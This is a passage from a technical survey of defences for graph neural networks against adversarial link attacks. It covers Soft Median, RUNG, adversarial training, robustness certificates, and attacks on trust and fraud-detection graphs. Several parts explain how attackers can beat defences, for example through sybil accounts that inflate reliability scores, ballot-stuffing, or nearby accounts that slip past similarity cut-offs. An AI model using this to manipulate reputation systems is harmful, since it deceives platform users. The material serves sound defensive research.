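The median more than doubles the GCN's score on Cora, but its 4.59 out of 15 is a weighted average accuracy of only 31%. Most nodes have so few links that several false neighbours soon outnumber the real ones. Nettack was also used here as a transfer attack rather than an adaptive one.

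### Soft Median: trust from agreement

A median uses only the middle one or two values in each dimension and wastes the rest. Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale*, propose a compromise called Soft Median. It is a weighted mean in which each weight depends on the message's distance from the median $\bar x$:

$$\sum_j s_jx_j,\qquad s_j=\frac{\exp\big(-\|x_j-\bar x\|/(T\sqrt d)\big)}{\sum_k\exp\big(-\|x_k-\bar x\|/(T\sqrt d)\big)}$$

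Here $d$ is the number of dimensions, and the temperature $T$ sets how strict the weighting is. As $T$ approaches 0, only the message nearest the median counts, and for very large $T$ the result is the plain mean. The breakdown point is 1/2 for any finite $T$, because a message's weight falls exponentially with its distance from the median, which more than offsets any growth in the message.

The trust score here comes from agreement among the neighbours. An earlier version, the Soft Medoid from *Reliable Graph Neural Networks via Robust Aggregation* (2020), has the same breakdown point but compares every message with every other, which takes far more time and memory at nodes with many links.

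The first worked example shows how agreement helps and when it fails. The target's own message is 0.1, its three honest neighbours send 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, and every false neighbour sends −2.0. The table uses $T = 0.5$ and leaves out the degree fractions. For comparison, the last column shows a weighted mean with trust scores from some other source of information, 0.1 for every false link and 1 for everything else.

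| False neighbours | Plain mean | Median | Soft Median | Trust score of 0.1 on false links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.08 | +0.40 | +0.41 | +0.34 |
| 3 | −0.63 | +0.10 | +0.28 | +0.23 |
| 5 | −0.93 | −2.00 | −1.98 | +0.13 |

Soft Median gives a single false neighbour 0.3% of the weight. A more extreme message would do even less harm, and the attacker's best choice is a message of about −0.1, which lowers the result only to +0.36. With five false neighbours against four honest messages, the median is a false message, so Soft Median discards the honest messages as outliers and does worse than the plain mean. The method in the last column still gives the right class, because its scores don't depend on which messages are in the majority.

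Geisler and colleagues first tested Soft Median with transfer attacks. When they changed 10% of Cora-ML's links, a GCN had an accuracy of 64.5% and RGCN 66.4%. Their most accurate Soft Median model scored 77.0%. It is built on PPRGo, a network that aggregates once over the nodes that a random walk from the target visits most often. PPRGo without Soft Median scored 70.0%, so nearly half of the lead over the GCN came from the underlying network.

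Soft Median also works on very large graphs. On a graph of 111 million papers, Geisler and colleagues attacked single nodes with a budget of a quarter of each node's links. They computed the attack directly on PPRGo, without a stand-in model. It succeeded on around 90% of the targets when PPRGo had no defence and on 30% when it used Soft Median.

In the adaptive tests on Cora-ML in *Robust Graph Neural Networks via Unbiased Aggregation*, Soft Median lost most of its advantage over a GCN as the attack budget grew. When the attacker could make as many changes as the target had links, Soft Median classified 46.7% of the targets correctly, compared with 2.7% for the GCN. At one and a half times that budget, Soft Median's accuracy fell to 8.0%.

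Counting messages may explain the sudden drop. A target with $d$ links has $d+1$ honest messages, including its own. An attacker who makes $d$ changes can't create a false majority with any mix of added and deleted links, but $1.5d$ changes are enough at any target with more than two links. The count is approximate because a network that has several layers, or that collects messages from further away, also uses messages from outside the immediate neighbourhood.

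### Why an absolute-value penalty still lets damage build up

Hou, Feng and colleagues, who ran those tests, noticed that Soft Median and two other defences, TWIRLS and ElasticGNN, had very similar accuracy curves despite quite different designs. They explain this by treating aggregation as an estimation problem. Each node has a true vector, its links are noisy evidence about it, and the network looks for vectors that make the following sum small:

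$$\sum_{(i,j)}\rho(y_{ij})+\lambda\sum_i\|f_i-f_i^{(0)}\|^2,\qquad y_{ij}=\Big\|\frac{f_i}{\sqrt{d_i}}-\frac{f_j}{\sqrt{d_j}}\Big\|$$

The first part penalises linked nodes for having different vectors. The second part keeps each vector $f_i$ close to $f_i^{(0)}$, which a small network computes from the node's own features. The penalty $\rho$ determines how much each link counts. Leaving out constant factors, the weights are:

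| Penalty $\rho(y)$ | Link weight | Pull on the node (weight × distance) |
|---|---|---|
| $y^2$ | the same for all links | grows with distance |
| $y$ | $1/y$ | the same at every distance |
| Minimax concave penalty | $\max(0,\ 1/y-1/\gamma)$ | falls with distance and is zero from $\gamma$ onwards |

A GCN corresponds to the squared penalty, under which the most distant neighbour pulls hardest. Soft Median, TWIRLS and ElasticGNN all approximate the absolute-value penalty in the second row. That penalty's weight of $1/y$ falls just fast enough to bound the damage from one message. But every false link still pulls with the same force at any distance, so ten pull ten times as hard as one. Hou and colleagues call this accumulated error "estimation bias".

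Their own method, RUNG, uses the minimax concave penalty:

$$\rho(y)=y-\frac{y^2}{2\gamma}\ \text{ for } y<\gamma,\qquad \rho(y)=\frac{\gamma}{2}\ \text{ for } y\ge\gamma$$

RUNG weights close neighbours much as the absolute-value penalty does. Its own penalty is flat from distance $\gamma$ onwards, so links beyond that distance get no weight. RUNG applies a small feature network and then ten aggregation layers, recalculating the weights in each aggregation layer.

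In the worked example, let $\gamma=1$ and $\lambda=0.25$, and let the target start from its own value of 0.1. In one layer the target moves to the weighted mean of its neighbours' messages and its own starting value:

$$f\leftarrow\frac{\sum_jW_jx_j+\lambda f^{(0)}}{\sum_jW_j+\lambda}$$

The honest neighbours get weights of 1, 1.5 and 2.33. The false neighbours are at a distance of 2.1 and get zero weight, so the result is +0.45 no matter how many there are. With the absolute-value penalty, the result is +0.33 with one false neighbour, +0.10 with three and −0.09 with five.

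RUNG can withstand a false majority because it measures distance from the target's own vector rather than from the neighbours' median. It therefore depends on the target's own features. If the target's words were misleading enough to give it a starting value of −1.2, RUNG would ignore all three honest neighbours and use the false ones. A GAT with a very steep attention score has the same weakness.

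The table gives accuracy on Cora-ML targets under the adaptive attack, which Hou and colleagues computed with projected gradient descent on each defended model. Budgets are again percentages of the target's links.

| Model | No attack | 20% | 50% | 100% | 150% | 200% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 82.7 | 40.7 | 12.0 | 2.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Soft Median | 80.0 | 72.7 | 62.7 | 46.7 | 8.0 | 8.7 |
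| RUNG with absolute-value penalty | 84.0 | 72.7 | 62.7 | 53.3 | 22.0 | 14.0 |
| RUNG | 84.0 | 75.3 | 72.7 | 70.7 | 69.3 | 69.3 |
| Features only | 72.6 | 72.6 | 72.6 | 72.6 | 72.6 | 72.6 |

The two RUNG rows differ only in the penalty, so the cut-off explains nearly all of the difference at large budgets. Adding a cut-off to TWIRLS also raised its accuracy at the 200% budget, from 12.0% to 40.7%.

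At attack budgets of 50% and above, RUNG is about as accurate as a network that ignores the links (last row), though its accuracy varies by seven to eleven points between data splits. It was the only defence in this test that used the links when they were sound and lost little when they weren't. But under a strong attack on one node, it recovers hardly any useful evidence from the graph.

Global attacks leave more for a defence to recover. With 20% of all links changed, RUNG scored 71.8%, Soft Median 69.5% and the features-only network, which ignores the graph, 65.0%. GNNGuard (63.1%), the GCN (60.9%) and RGCN (59.8%) all scored below the features-only network. With 40% changed, RUNG was level with the features-only network and every other defence scored lower.

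RUNG's figures may overstate its robustness. Its weights are exactly zero beyond $\gamma$, so a gradient search may overlook some harmful links, as with GNNGuard's cut-off. However, Hou and colleagues found that attackers of RUNG mostly added links between nodes with similar vectors, as the design should force them to do.

### Adversarial training

Soft Median and RUNG fix the form of their weighting rule in advance. Adversarial training lets the network learn how far to rely on its links, by attacking it while it trains:

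$$\min_\theta\ \max_{\hat A}\ \sum_{u\ \text{labelled}}\ell\big(f_\theta(\hat A,X)_u,\,y_u\big)$$

In adversarial training, the defender computes a new attack on the current network at every step, then adjusts the parameters $\theta$ to do better on the attacked graph. PA-GNN also learns from planted links, but they come from a fixed attack that doesn't adapt as the network changes.

Xu and colleagues, whose projected gradient descent attack appears earlier, had already used this idea and reported gains. In *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks*, Gosch, Geisler and colleagues (2023) show that those gains came mostly from the way the defence was tested. In the usual test, the network has access to the clean graph during training, including the test nodes and their links. An attacker then changes the links, and the network classifies the same nodes again. A network could pass this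 test perfectly without learning anything about false links, by storing the clean graph and using it in place of the altered one.

The earlier method used self-training, in which a first network labels all the unlabelled nodes on the clean graph and a second network trains on those labels. Self-training alone produced most of the robustness, and adversarial training without it sometimes made the network less robust.

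Gosch and colleagues therefore removed the test nodes from the training graph and added them only for the evaluation. They also introduced an attack, LR-BCD, that limits the changes at each node, usually to half the node's number of links, as well as the changes across the whole graph. With only the whole-graph limit, an attacker can replace all the links of many nodes, and a network trained against such attacks learns to ignore links almost entirely.

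Their third change was to the network. A GCN has a fixed way of passing messages, so training on attacks can't alter it much. They used GPRGNN, which computes

$$\text{softmax}\Big(\sum_{k=0}^{K}c_k\,L^kH\Big)$$

where $H$ holds vectors computed from each node's own features, $L$ is the table of links with the GCN's degree fractions, and $L^kH$ collects information from $k$ steps away. Training sets the coefficients $c_k$. With $c_0=1$ and the others at zero, the network ignores the graph.

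In effect, GPRGNN learns one trust score for each distance, not one for each link. In the first worked example, the GCN's sum under attack was −0.161 and the target's own message was 0.1. Weighting the message by $c_0=0.8$ and the sum by $c_1=0.2$ gives +0.048, so the target is classified correctly. The network has learned to rely less on all the target's neighbours, including those joined by genuine links, rather than to detect the false link.

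The next table gives accuracy on Citeseer under adaptive attacks that change links after training, with a budget of 25% of the target nodes' links. "Trained on attacks" means adversarial training with LR-BCD.

| Model | No attack | Attack with limit per node | Attack without limit per node |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 72.0 | 45.3 | 38.0 |
| GCN, trained on attacks | 71.8 | 56.2 | 46.1 |
| GAT | 68.4 | 29.4 | 35.7 |
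| GAT, trained on attacks | 72.8 | 53.7 | 51.1 |
| Soft Median | 72.9 | 61.5 | 52.6 |
| GPRGNN | 74.2 | 50.8 | 45.9 |
| GPRGNN, trained on attacks | 73.7 | 70.1 | 60.9 |

Under the attack with a per-node limit on changes, GPRGNN gains about 19 points from adversarial training, and it loses almost nothing on the clean graph. The GAT gains even more but remains well behind. Ordinary training does not teach attention to give false links less weight, and these results suggest that including attacks in training can. The figures for the ordinarily trained GAT call for caution, because the attack with the per-node limit did more damage than the one without it. The attack without the limit could have made all the same changes, so its search must have missed more damaging options.

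Adversarial training also helps where similarity rules work poorly. On Squirrel, a heterophilous graph, the limited attack reduced a GCN's accuracy from 42.0% to 15.8%, but reduced the adversarially trained GPRGNN's accuracy only from 37.8% to 33.8%.

The method protects best against the kind of attack used in training. When Gosch and colleagues trained GPRGNN on attacks without per-node limits, it scored 64.3% against the unlimited attack, 3.4 points more than in the table. Its score against the limited attack was slightly lower than in the table. The method also requires a clean graph for training, so it doesn't address poisoning.

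### Language models and training order

LLM4RGNN, one of the newer designs, takes its trust scores from outside the graph neural network. It uses a language model's relevance ratings, from 1 to 6, to guide which links it removes and adds. Because the ratings come from the texts rather than a vote among neighbours, they don't automatically fail when most of a node's neighbours are false.

LLM4RGNN's main results are strong, but the attacks were not adaptive. After Metattack had changed 20% of the links in ogbn-arxiv, LLM4RGNN raised a GCN's accuracy from 34.0% to 69.2%. On Cora, with five Nettack changes per target, it raised the GCN's accuracy from 55.1% to 84.1%. It also helped against DICE, an attack not used to train the language model, raising accuracy from 71.6% to 79.5% when DICE changed 40% of Cora's links.

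Zhang and colleagues ran one limited adaptive test, on Pubmed. They gave the attacker access to the fine-tuned language model and let it add only links that the model rated 4 or higher, which the defence would not remove. With 10% of links changed, the GCN scored 81.5% without the defence and 84.8% with it.

That is encouraging, but the attack was weak. The undefended GCN lost only four points, compared with 18 under ordinary Metattack at the same budget. Zhang and colleagues argue that links with high ratings are less harmful and that the added links repair some of the remaining damage. Both explanations are plausible, but in a stronger test the attacker would search for the most harmful highly rated links and also try to manipulate the step that adds links.

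In *Revisiting Adversarial Robustness of GNNs against Structural Attacks*, Ai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) change the order of training rather than how neighbours are weighted. They reason that a structural attack can't alter what the features reveal about the classes and can only reduce what the links reveal beyond that. They also reason that the attacker chooses the links to do harm in combination with those particular features. Their first method trains the network on features alone and then fine-tunes it with the links. Their second introduces the links gradually.

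Under Metattack with 20% of Cora's links changed, the two methods improved a GCN's accuracy by 15.2% and 16.9%. They also raised the Jaccard filter's accuracy from 75.2% to 80.0% and 81.2%. Both add only one setting and hardly slow down training. Ai and colleagues assume an attacker with full knowledge of the network, but standard Metattack plans its changes for a stand-in model that trains on features and links together, so these gains don't show that the methods would withstand an attacker who simulates the new training order.

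### What certificates guarantee

A certificate, unlike an attack, gives a lower bound on robustness. This bound holds against every attacker within the budget, including those who know the defence.

Gosch and colleagues used a certificate called sparse smoothing, which works with any network. The method makes many random copies of the graph, dropping each link with 60% probability and adding each missing link with 1% probability. The network classifies a node in every copy, and the majority class becomes the prediction. If the majority is large enough, provably no small change to the original graph can alter that prediction.

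The proof depends on how much one change to the graph can shift the random copies. A link that is absent from the original graph appears in 1% of the copies, but if an attacker adds it to the original, it appears in 40%. In the worst case, every copy that contains the link votes for the wrong class. With two classes, the correct class then needs about 83% of the votes to be safe against one added link and about 99% to be safe against three.

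Certified accuracy is the share of nodes that the majority vote classifies correctly and the proof covers. Against three added links on Citeseer, it was 1.7% for a GCN, 44.1% for GPRGNN, 62.0% for Soft Median and 69.1% for GPRGNN with adversarial training. Against five deleted links, it was 4.8% for the GCN and 69.8% for the adversarially trained GPRGNN. The ranking agrees with the results of adaptive attacks on the same graph, which makes it less likely that those attacks failed to find Soft Median's or GPRGNN's weak points.

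The GCN's low figures are partly due to the random copies. Citeseer has more than 2,000 papers, so adding each missing link with a 1% chance gives a typical paper over 20 random links, far more than it had originally. Even without an attack, this noise reduced the GCN's accuracy from 72.0% to 38.3%. The certificate therefore favours networks that rely little on any single link, and a network that did not use the graph would be certified against any number of changes to it.

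The guarantee applies to the majority vote over the random copies, not to the original network on its own. Because it is based on a sample of 100,000 copies, Gosch and colleagues state it at a significance level of 5%. It covers only changes made after training, so it does not cover attacks that poison the training graph.

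## What if the graph itself records who trusts whom?

The defences described so far compute trust scores from features, links or a network's own predictions. On some platforms, users state whom they trust, and a model can use those statements directly. The Bitcoin-OTC graph holds 35,592 dated ratings, about 90% of them positive, among 5,881 users of a cryptocurrency trading platform. Bitcoin-Alpha is a smaller graph of the same kind. On the review site Epinions, users rated products and recorded which other users they trusted. The version of the Epinions dataset that researchers use has 9,163 users and 311,158 trust links.

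Trust prediction uses such a record to predict whether one user will trust another. The model classifies a pair of users instead of a single node, and their order matters because Ann may trust Bob while Bob distrusts Ann. A graph neural network computes a vector for each user from past ratings, and a final layer turns the two users' vectors into a prediction.

The Bitcoin graphs record both trust and distrust. Epinions records only trust, so researchers sample random pairs of unlinked users and label them as distrust, although most such pairs have probably never come across each other.

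### Attacks on a reputation

An attacker on such a platform needs only an account to add a link, and can choose the rating attached to it. In a bad-mouthing attack, several accounts agree to give an honest user undeserved negative ratings. In a good-mouthing attack, also called ballot-stuffing, they give a dishonest user undeserved positive ratings. In an on-off attack, a user alternates between honest and dishonest behaviour, so that the good periods hide the bad ones.

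*DGTEN* (Usman and Lee, 2025) simulates these attacks with fixed rules. The false-praise attack targets a random tenth of the users who receive more distrust than trust. A target with 12 existing links gets 12 fake positive ratings, one from each of the 12 users furthest from it in the graph. Bad-mouthing works the same way, with negative ratings for users who are mostly trusted. In a slow version of the praise attack, the share of mostly distrusted users who get fake ratings grows in equal steps to a maximum of 15%.

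Their on-off attack runs the bad-mouthing attack in one period and adds no false ratings in the next. This is simpler than the behaviour it is named after, because nobody in the simulation earns a good reputation through honest trading and then abuses it. That case is harder for a model that relies on past ratings.

### DGTEN: similar raters count for more

DGTEN divides the history into periods and builds a graph for each. It represents every user and every rating as a Gaussian, as RGCN does for nodes, but the spread of the Gaussian has no effect on the weights. The weights depend only on the likeness of the two users' mean vectors. For each link, DGTEN computes $c$, the cosine similarity plus 1, and $q$, a version of the Jaccard similarity for continuous numbers (the sum of the smaller entries divided by the sum of the larger ones). It sets $c$ to zero below a threshold, which is 1.4 for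 Bitcoin-OTC, and $q$ to zero below 0.05. It then combines them:

$$s=\frac{c^2+q^2}{c+q}$$

As in GNNGuard, each neighbour's weight is proportional to its score, and the user's own vector gets the weight it would have in a plain average. The table gives an example for a user with two honest raters and one false rater. The last column shows the weights if the false rater's cosine rises from 0.3 to 0.4.

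| Sender | Cosine | Jaccard | Weight | Weight, false cosine 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest rater 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.37 | 0.28 |
| Honest rater 2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| False rater | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.23 |
| User itself | – | – | 0.25 | 0.25 |

At 0.3, the false rater fails the cosine test but keeps a little weight because it passes the Jaccard test. At 0.4, it passes both and counts almost as much as in a plain average. The cut-off again provides most of the protection.

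The weight applies to both the rater's vector and the rating, but the similarity formula doesn't use that rating. If a careful trader distrusts a swindler, the two are probably unlike each other, so DGTEN could discount the trader's honest warning along with the malicious ratings. Usman and Lee justify the similarity rule with homophily ratios of 0.90 for Bitcoin-OTC and 0.94 for Bitcoin-Alpha. Those ratios almost equal the graphs' shares of positive ratings (90.0% and 93.7%), so they may show only that most ratings are positive, not that linked users are alike.

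The spreads serve as a diagnostic, so a platform could, for example, send users with a high average spread to a human reviewer. DGTEN adds up standard deviations instead of variances, which is correct if the neighbours' errors are perfectly correlated. Averaging two messages that each have a standard deviation of 0.3 therefore gives a standard deviation of 0.3, whereas independent errors would give 0.21. This is more cautious than RGCN's rule and perhaps more realistic for raters who collude. To follow changes over time, DGTEN applies attention across the periods and then fits a differential equation to what the attention did not predict. This part of the model uses only the means.

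Usman and Lee mainly report the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for perfect predictions and about 0 for guessing. Plain accuracy would be misleading, since a model that always predicts trust is right 90% of the time on Bitcoin-OTC. Without an attack, DGTEN's MCC for the next period was 0.437 on Bitcoin-OTC and 0.405 on Bitcoin-Alpha. TrustGuard, an earlier model that also removes links between dissimilar users, scored 0.389 and 0.362.

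When predicting the next period on Bitcoin-OTC, DGTEN kept about 94% to 98% of its clean performance under the praise attacks and about 94% under the on-off attack. The table shows its lead over TrustGuard.

| Prediction | No attack | Good-mouthing | Bad-mouthing | On-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin-OTC, next period | 12.3% | 8.3% | – | 11.2% |
| Bitcoin-OTC, next three periods | 9.7% | – | 7.7% | 10.2% |
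| Bitcoin-Alpha, next period | 11.9% | – | 3.8% | 4.5% |

If the attack figures refer to MCC, as the clean ones do, DGTEN's lead usually shrank under attack. Its advantage seems to come more from better prediction in general than from a better defence. On clean Bitcoin-OTC, removing the similarity weights lowered its MCC only from 0.437 to 0.431, while replacing the non-linear layers in its attention over time lowered it to 0.387.

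On Bitcoin-Alpha, the defended model did 2.3% better under false praise than without an attack. Usman and Lee think this is because the graph is sparser, which makes bad links easier to isolate. But since the model did better under this attack, it was not a demanding test of the defence.

None of these attacks was adaptive. They also used raters far from the target, who probably have unfamiliar neighbours and are therefore easy for a similarity rule to detect. An attacker who knew the rule would use accounts close to the target, or accounts that had first copied its neighbours' ratings. Usman and Lee acknowledge that coordinated attackers could create artificial similarity, and warn that a quick attack can cancel itself out within one period and leave no trace in that period's graph.

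### CAT: trust in a particular context

A person may judge electronics well but know nothing about clothes, so *CAT* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) predicts trust separately for each product category. Its graph contains both users and products, and each message is the sum of three vectors, for the neighbour, the time gap and the rating or trust link. One attention step sets the weight of each type of neighbour (user or product), and another sets the weight of each individual neighbour. CAT then predicts trust in every category and combines the predictions with learned weights. The data contain no category-specific trust labels, so the training loss uses only the combined prediction.

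CAT has no separate score for suspicious links. It learns its attention weights from the ordinary classification loss. Among neighbours of one type, its formula again adds a term for the target to a term for the neighbour, as a GAT's does. Wang and colleagues expect robustness to come from the variety of evidence, because a successful attacker has to get several things right at once. That is plausible, but to save time on Epinions, CAT uses only a node's 30 most recent neighbours, so an attacker who adds 30 new links might push all of a user's earlier links out of the calculation.

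Wang and colleagues tested two kinds of poisoning on Epinions. Trust-oriented attacks target the reputations of particular users, in this case through collusive bad-mouthing. Structure-oriented attacks change links anywhere in the graph to exploit weaknesses of graph neural networks. For the structure-oriented attacks, they used T-Spear, which was designed for networks that process dated links. The attacker sees the whole graph and may train a stand-in model, but doesn't know CAT's design and can't query it, so this is a transfer attack.

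For users who were already in the training data, CAT's performance fell by at most 0.95% under the trust-oriented attack and 3.39% under the structure-oriented one. These users have histories that can outweigh some false links. New users are harder to judge even without an attack. When CAT trained on the first 70% of the trust links, its mean reciprocal rank (MRR) was 0.603 for known users and 0.408 for new ones. MRR is the average of a score that is 1 if the true link ranks first among the candidates, 1/2 if it ranks second, and so on.

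The researchers also designed an adaptive attack that targets CAT's distinguishing feature by manipulating interactions across product categories. Because CAT computes a category's vector by averaging its products, such interactions could make the categories look alike and the separate predictions less informative. An attacker could also exploit the 30-neighbour limit.

### TCHG: three kinds of evidence

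Liao, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *TCHG*, argue that a single attention weight mixes up three questions: whether the source is reliable, whether its recent behaviour is normal, and whether its opinion applies to the present situation. TCHG gives each its own part in the message from user $i$ to user $j$:

$$m_{ij}=g_i\,\rho_{ij}\,h_iW_{ij},\qquad g_i=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\tau_i-0.45)/0.2}}$$

The reliability score $\tau_i$ lies between 0 and 1. A small network computes it from statistics such as the number of trust links the user has given and received, the user's activity and the length of their history. The factor $\rho_{ij}$, also between 0 and 1, depends on behaviour, including how many products both users have rated and whether their ratings have suddenly changed. The context determines $W_{ij}$, a mixture of four trained matrices.

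Liao and colleagues call $g_i$ an admission gate, but its value never reaches zero. A reliability of 0.8 gives a gate value of 0.85, and a reliability of 0.1 gives 0.15. A source with the highest possible reliability counts only about ten times as much as one with the lowest, unless $\rho_{ij}$ lowers the weight further. As in RGCN, the weights need not add up to one, because TCHG divides the sum of the messages by the number of neighbours.

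An attacker can also influence $\tau_i$. One of its inputs is the share of a user's trust links that the user received rather than gave. For an account that has received 2 and given 8, the share is 20%. If 30 fake accounts declare their trust in it, the share rises to 80%, and its activity count also rises. The network also uses other statistics, so the gate may not open fully, but much of the evidence comes from links that attackers can create.

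Separate memories let the three kinds of evidence fade at different speeds. After 20 units of time, 74% of the stored reliability remains, 41% of the behaviour and 17% of the context. This should help against users who behave well before cheating, because $\rho_{ij}$ can react to the change in behaviour even though their reputation fades slowly. With $g_i$ at 0.85, a fall in $\rho_{ij}$ from 0.9 to 0.3 reduces the combined factor from 0.77 to 0.26. Cheating that doesn't show in the ratings would leave the combined factor unchanged.

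With the first 70% of Epinions links used for training, TCHG reached an MRR of 0.717 for known users, against 0.603 for CAT. Removing the gate lowered TCHG's MRR to 0.558, and removing the behaviour factor lowered it to 0.564. When Liao and colleagues supplied the same evidence as ordinary input features, the model scored 0.561. Using the evidence to control messages works much better than adding it to the features, at least in this design. TCHG also estimates how uncertain its predictions are, and discarding the more uncertain half raised the MRR to 0.970.

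Those results are for graphs without a deliberate attack, so they don't show whether an attacker could get past the gate, for example by collecting false declarations of trust. Liao and colleagues also evaluated robustness and say the results support the design.

### When a useful relation is cheap to forge

DGTEN, CAT and TCHG all learn how informative a link is, without considering what it would cost to fake. Dongmo and Fokam Ninyim (2026), in *When Is a Relation Worth Trusting?*, study fraud detectors on graphs with several kinds of link, which they call relations, and give every relation two prices. One is for adding a link and the other for removing a link to an accomplice. YelpChi, for example, is a graph of 45,954 reviews, of which 14.5% are fraudulent. Its three relations have these prices in two scenarios:

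| Two reviews share | How to add a link | How to avoid one | Cheap accounts: add / remove | Verified accounts: add / remove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A user | Post from an account with a history | Use a fresh account for each review | 2 / 0.5 | 25 / 25 |
| A product and month | Review that product in that month | Change the timing | 1 / 4 | 1 / 4 |
| A product and rating | Choose that rating | Give a rating that works against the campaign | 1 / 4 | 1 / 4 |

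After training, an attacker may change the links of each fraudulent review, within a budget for that review. Each change uses an amount of the budget that reflects its relative difficulty, so only the ratio of these amounts to the budget matters. In the low-difficulty scenario, a budget of 2 allows the attacker to remove four same-user links or add two links of either other kind.

A detector is in a *trust trap* if it beats the version of itself that ignores the graph on clean data, but does no better than that version under the worst attack the budget allows:

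$$\Delta_{\text{clean}}>0\geq\Delta_{\text{rob}}(B,c)$$

$\Delta$ is the detector's lead over the version that doesn't use the graph, $B$ is the budget, and $c$ is the list of prices. The trap threshold is the smallest budget that triggers the trap.

In a simplified model, in which every edit weakens a relation's signal by a fixed amount, Dongmo and Fokam Ninyim derive the threshold for a detector with the best weights for clean data:

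$$B_{\text{trap}}=\zeta_*(\zeta_*-\zeta_0)\ \min_r\frac{\kappa_r}{\zeta_r^2},\qquad \zeta_*^2=\zeta_0^2+\sum_r\zeta_r^2$$

Here $\zeta_0$ is the strength of the signal in the features, $\zeta_r$ is the strength of relation $r$, and $\kappa_r$ is the attack budget needed to cancel that relation completely. Suppose the features and two relations all have a strength of 1, and cancelling the relations takes budgets of 2 and 20. A detector that uses the features and both relations has an AUC of 0.96 on clean data, but a budget of about 2.5 is enough to trap it. If the designer drops the relation that is easier to cancel, the clean AUC falls to 0.92 and the budget needed to trap the detector rises to about 11.7. The features alone give an AUC of 0.84.

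A detector can also limit a relation's weight instead of dropping the relation. In the same model, the most robust detector keeps a relation's normal weight if cancelling it takes enough of the attacker's budget relative to that weight, and otherwise reduces the weight to a cap. With well-chosen caps, the graph keeps some value up to a budget of 22, the amount needed to cancel both relations.

### How common the trap is

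Dongmo and Fokam Ninyim tested detectors on five real or realistic graphs and a synthetic one. Detectors trained on clean graphs scored lower than their graph-free versions in 58 of 90 combinations of graph, model, prices and budget. The table gives AUC on YelpChi. The relational GCN has separate weights for each relation and is a different model from RGCN. CARE-GNN is a fraud detector that selects similar neighbours.

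| Model | No attack | Cheap accounts, budget 2 | Verified accounts, budget 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features only | 0.836 | 0.836 | 0.836 |
| Relational GCN | 0.915 | 0.043 | 0.639 |
| Relational GCN, trained on attacks | 0.866 | 0.679 | 0.834 |
| Network with GNNGuard's rule | 0.917 | 0.169 | 0.850 |
| CARE-GNN | 0.846 | 0.773 | 0.808 |

An AUC of 0.043 means that the detector ranks almost every disguised fraud as less suspicious than almost every honest review. Weighting by similarity hardly helps when accounts are easy to create. When accounts are verified, the detector with GNNGuard's rule performs slightly better than the features-only network, even though the attacker's budget is ten times as large.

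In these adaptive attacks, the attacker knows the detector, its accomplices and which labelled reviews are honest, and tests changes on the defended model. For models with hard cut-offs, such as GNNGuard's, Dongmo and Fokam Ninyim used only direct trials and transferred changes, so the worst-case AUC may be even lower. For relational GCNs and tree-based detectors, they added a search that scores each candidate change exactly, which lowered the AUC of the clean-trained models by a further median of 0.108.

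Part of the damage occurs at nodes that have no links of a given kind. In YelpChi, 82% of fraudulent reviews share a user with no other review. If an attacker adds one link to such a node, the new neighbour's message makes up the whole average for that relation, whereas at a node with ten links it would make up one-eleventh. Reducing the relation's weight everywhere doesn't solve this, because it also weakens the evidence at well-connected nodes.

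Dongmo and Fokam Ninyim propose a degree gate, which uses a relation only at nodes with at least $\tau$ links of that kind. If $\tau = 5$ and each added link uses 2 units of the attacker's budget, activating the relation at an isolated node takes 10 units. They prove, again for a simplified model with one relation, that such a gate beats any uniform reweighting if the relation is informative, some nodes are isolated on it, and the attacker's budget is too small to open or close gates. On the real graphs, only 2 of 17 relations benefited, with AUC gains of up to 0.021 and 0.061. On others, a badly chosen gate lowered AUC by up to 0.022.

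A platform can also make links more expensive to forge, but the relation with the cheapest links is not always the best one to harden. A relation's exposure is roughly the detector's reliance on it divided by the product of the price of a link and the number of links a node already has. A relation with a weight of 2, a price of 1 and four links per node has an exposure of 0.5. One with a weight of 1, a price of 0.5 and 20 links per node has an exposure of only 0.1, although its links are cheaper. For linear detectors, hardening the relation with the highest exposure raised the trap threshold most in 15 of 16 cases, while choosing by price or by informativeness picked the best relation in at most 7. For a tree-based detector, the exposure rule was right on only 2 of 5 graphs.

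Dongmo and Fokam Ninyim combine these ideas in a method that selects, from a few candidate detectors, the one that performs best under attack on validation data. In 82% of cases on the real graphs, it selected the detector that ignores the graph. With verified accounts on YelpChi, it used the graph and reached 0.897 under attack, compared with 0.836 for features alone. Its advantage was larger with 4 to 12 relations, but only on synthetic graphs.

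The main limitation is that every price is an assumption, because no platform supplied data on what forgery costs. When the researchers planned with wrong prices, the chosen detector did worse than a features-only one in 11 of 40 trials, in one case by 0.673 AUC, because a relation that was cheap to forge had looked expensive. Planning with the lowest plausible prices avoided nearly all such failures, but usually meant not using the graph. The method also needs plenty of known fraud cases for validation.

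### Are ratings better evidence than features?

A recorded rating can contain information that comparing features doesn't provide. For example, two traders with similar histories may differ in whether they deliver what they sell, and only the people who dealt with them know. An attacker also can't normally delete an honest user's complaint, but can outnumber it with false praise.

But the attacker can write ratings. In a purely structural attack, node features stay fixed, so a similarity score has at least one input that the attacker can't change. A score based on ratings, however, uses the same links that the attacker is editing. In DGTEN, recorded trust doesn't replace a computed trust score, because the model uses the similarity between two users to decide how far to believe a rating. Even that similarity comes partly from the ratings, through the users' learned vectors.

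False ratings also affect what the model learns to predict. False citations in Cora don't change a paper's topic, but in trust prediction the label is itself a rating, so a false rating in the training data can be both misleading evidence and a wrong label. A model that predicted every rating perfectly would also reproduce the false ratings from a smear campaign.

Recorded trust therefore seems to be better evidence only where forging it is expensive. The two YelpChi scenarios support this, although they rest on assumed prices and concern shared accounts, not ratings. A designer could give more weight to ratings from verified users, or to ratings that predate any reason to attack the target. Neither is a guarantee, since a patient attacker can buy old accounts or trade honestly for months before the first false rating.
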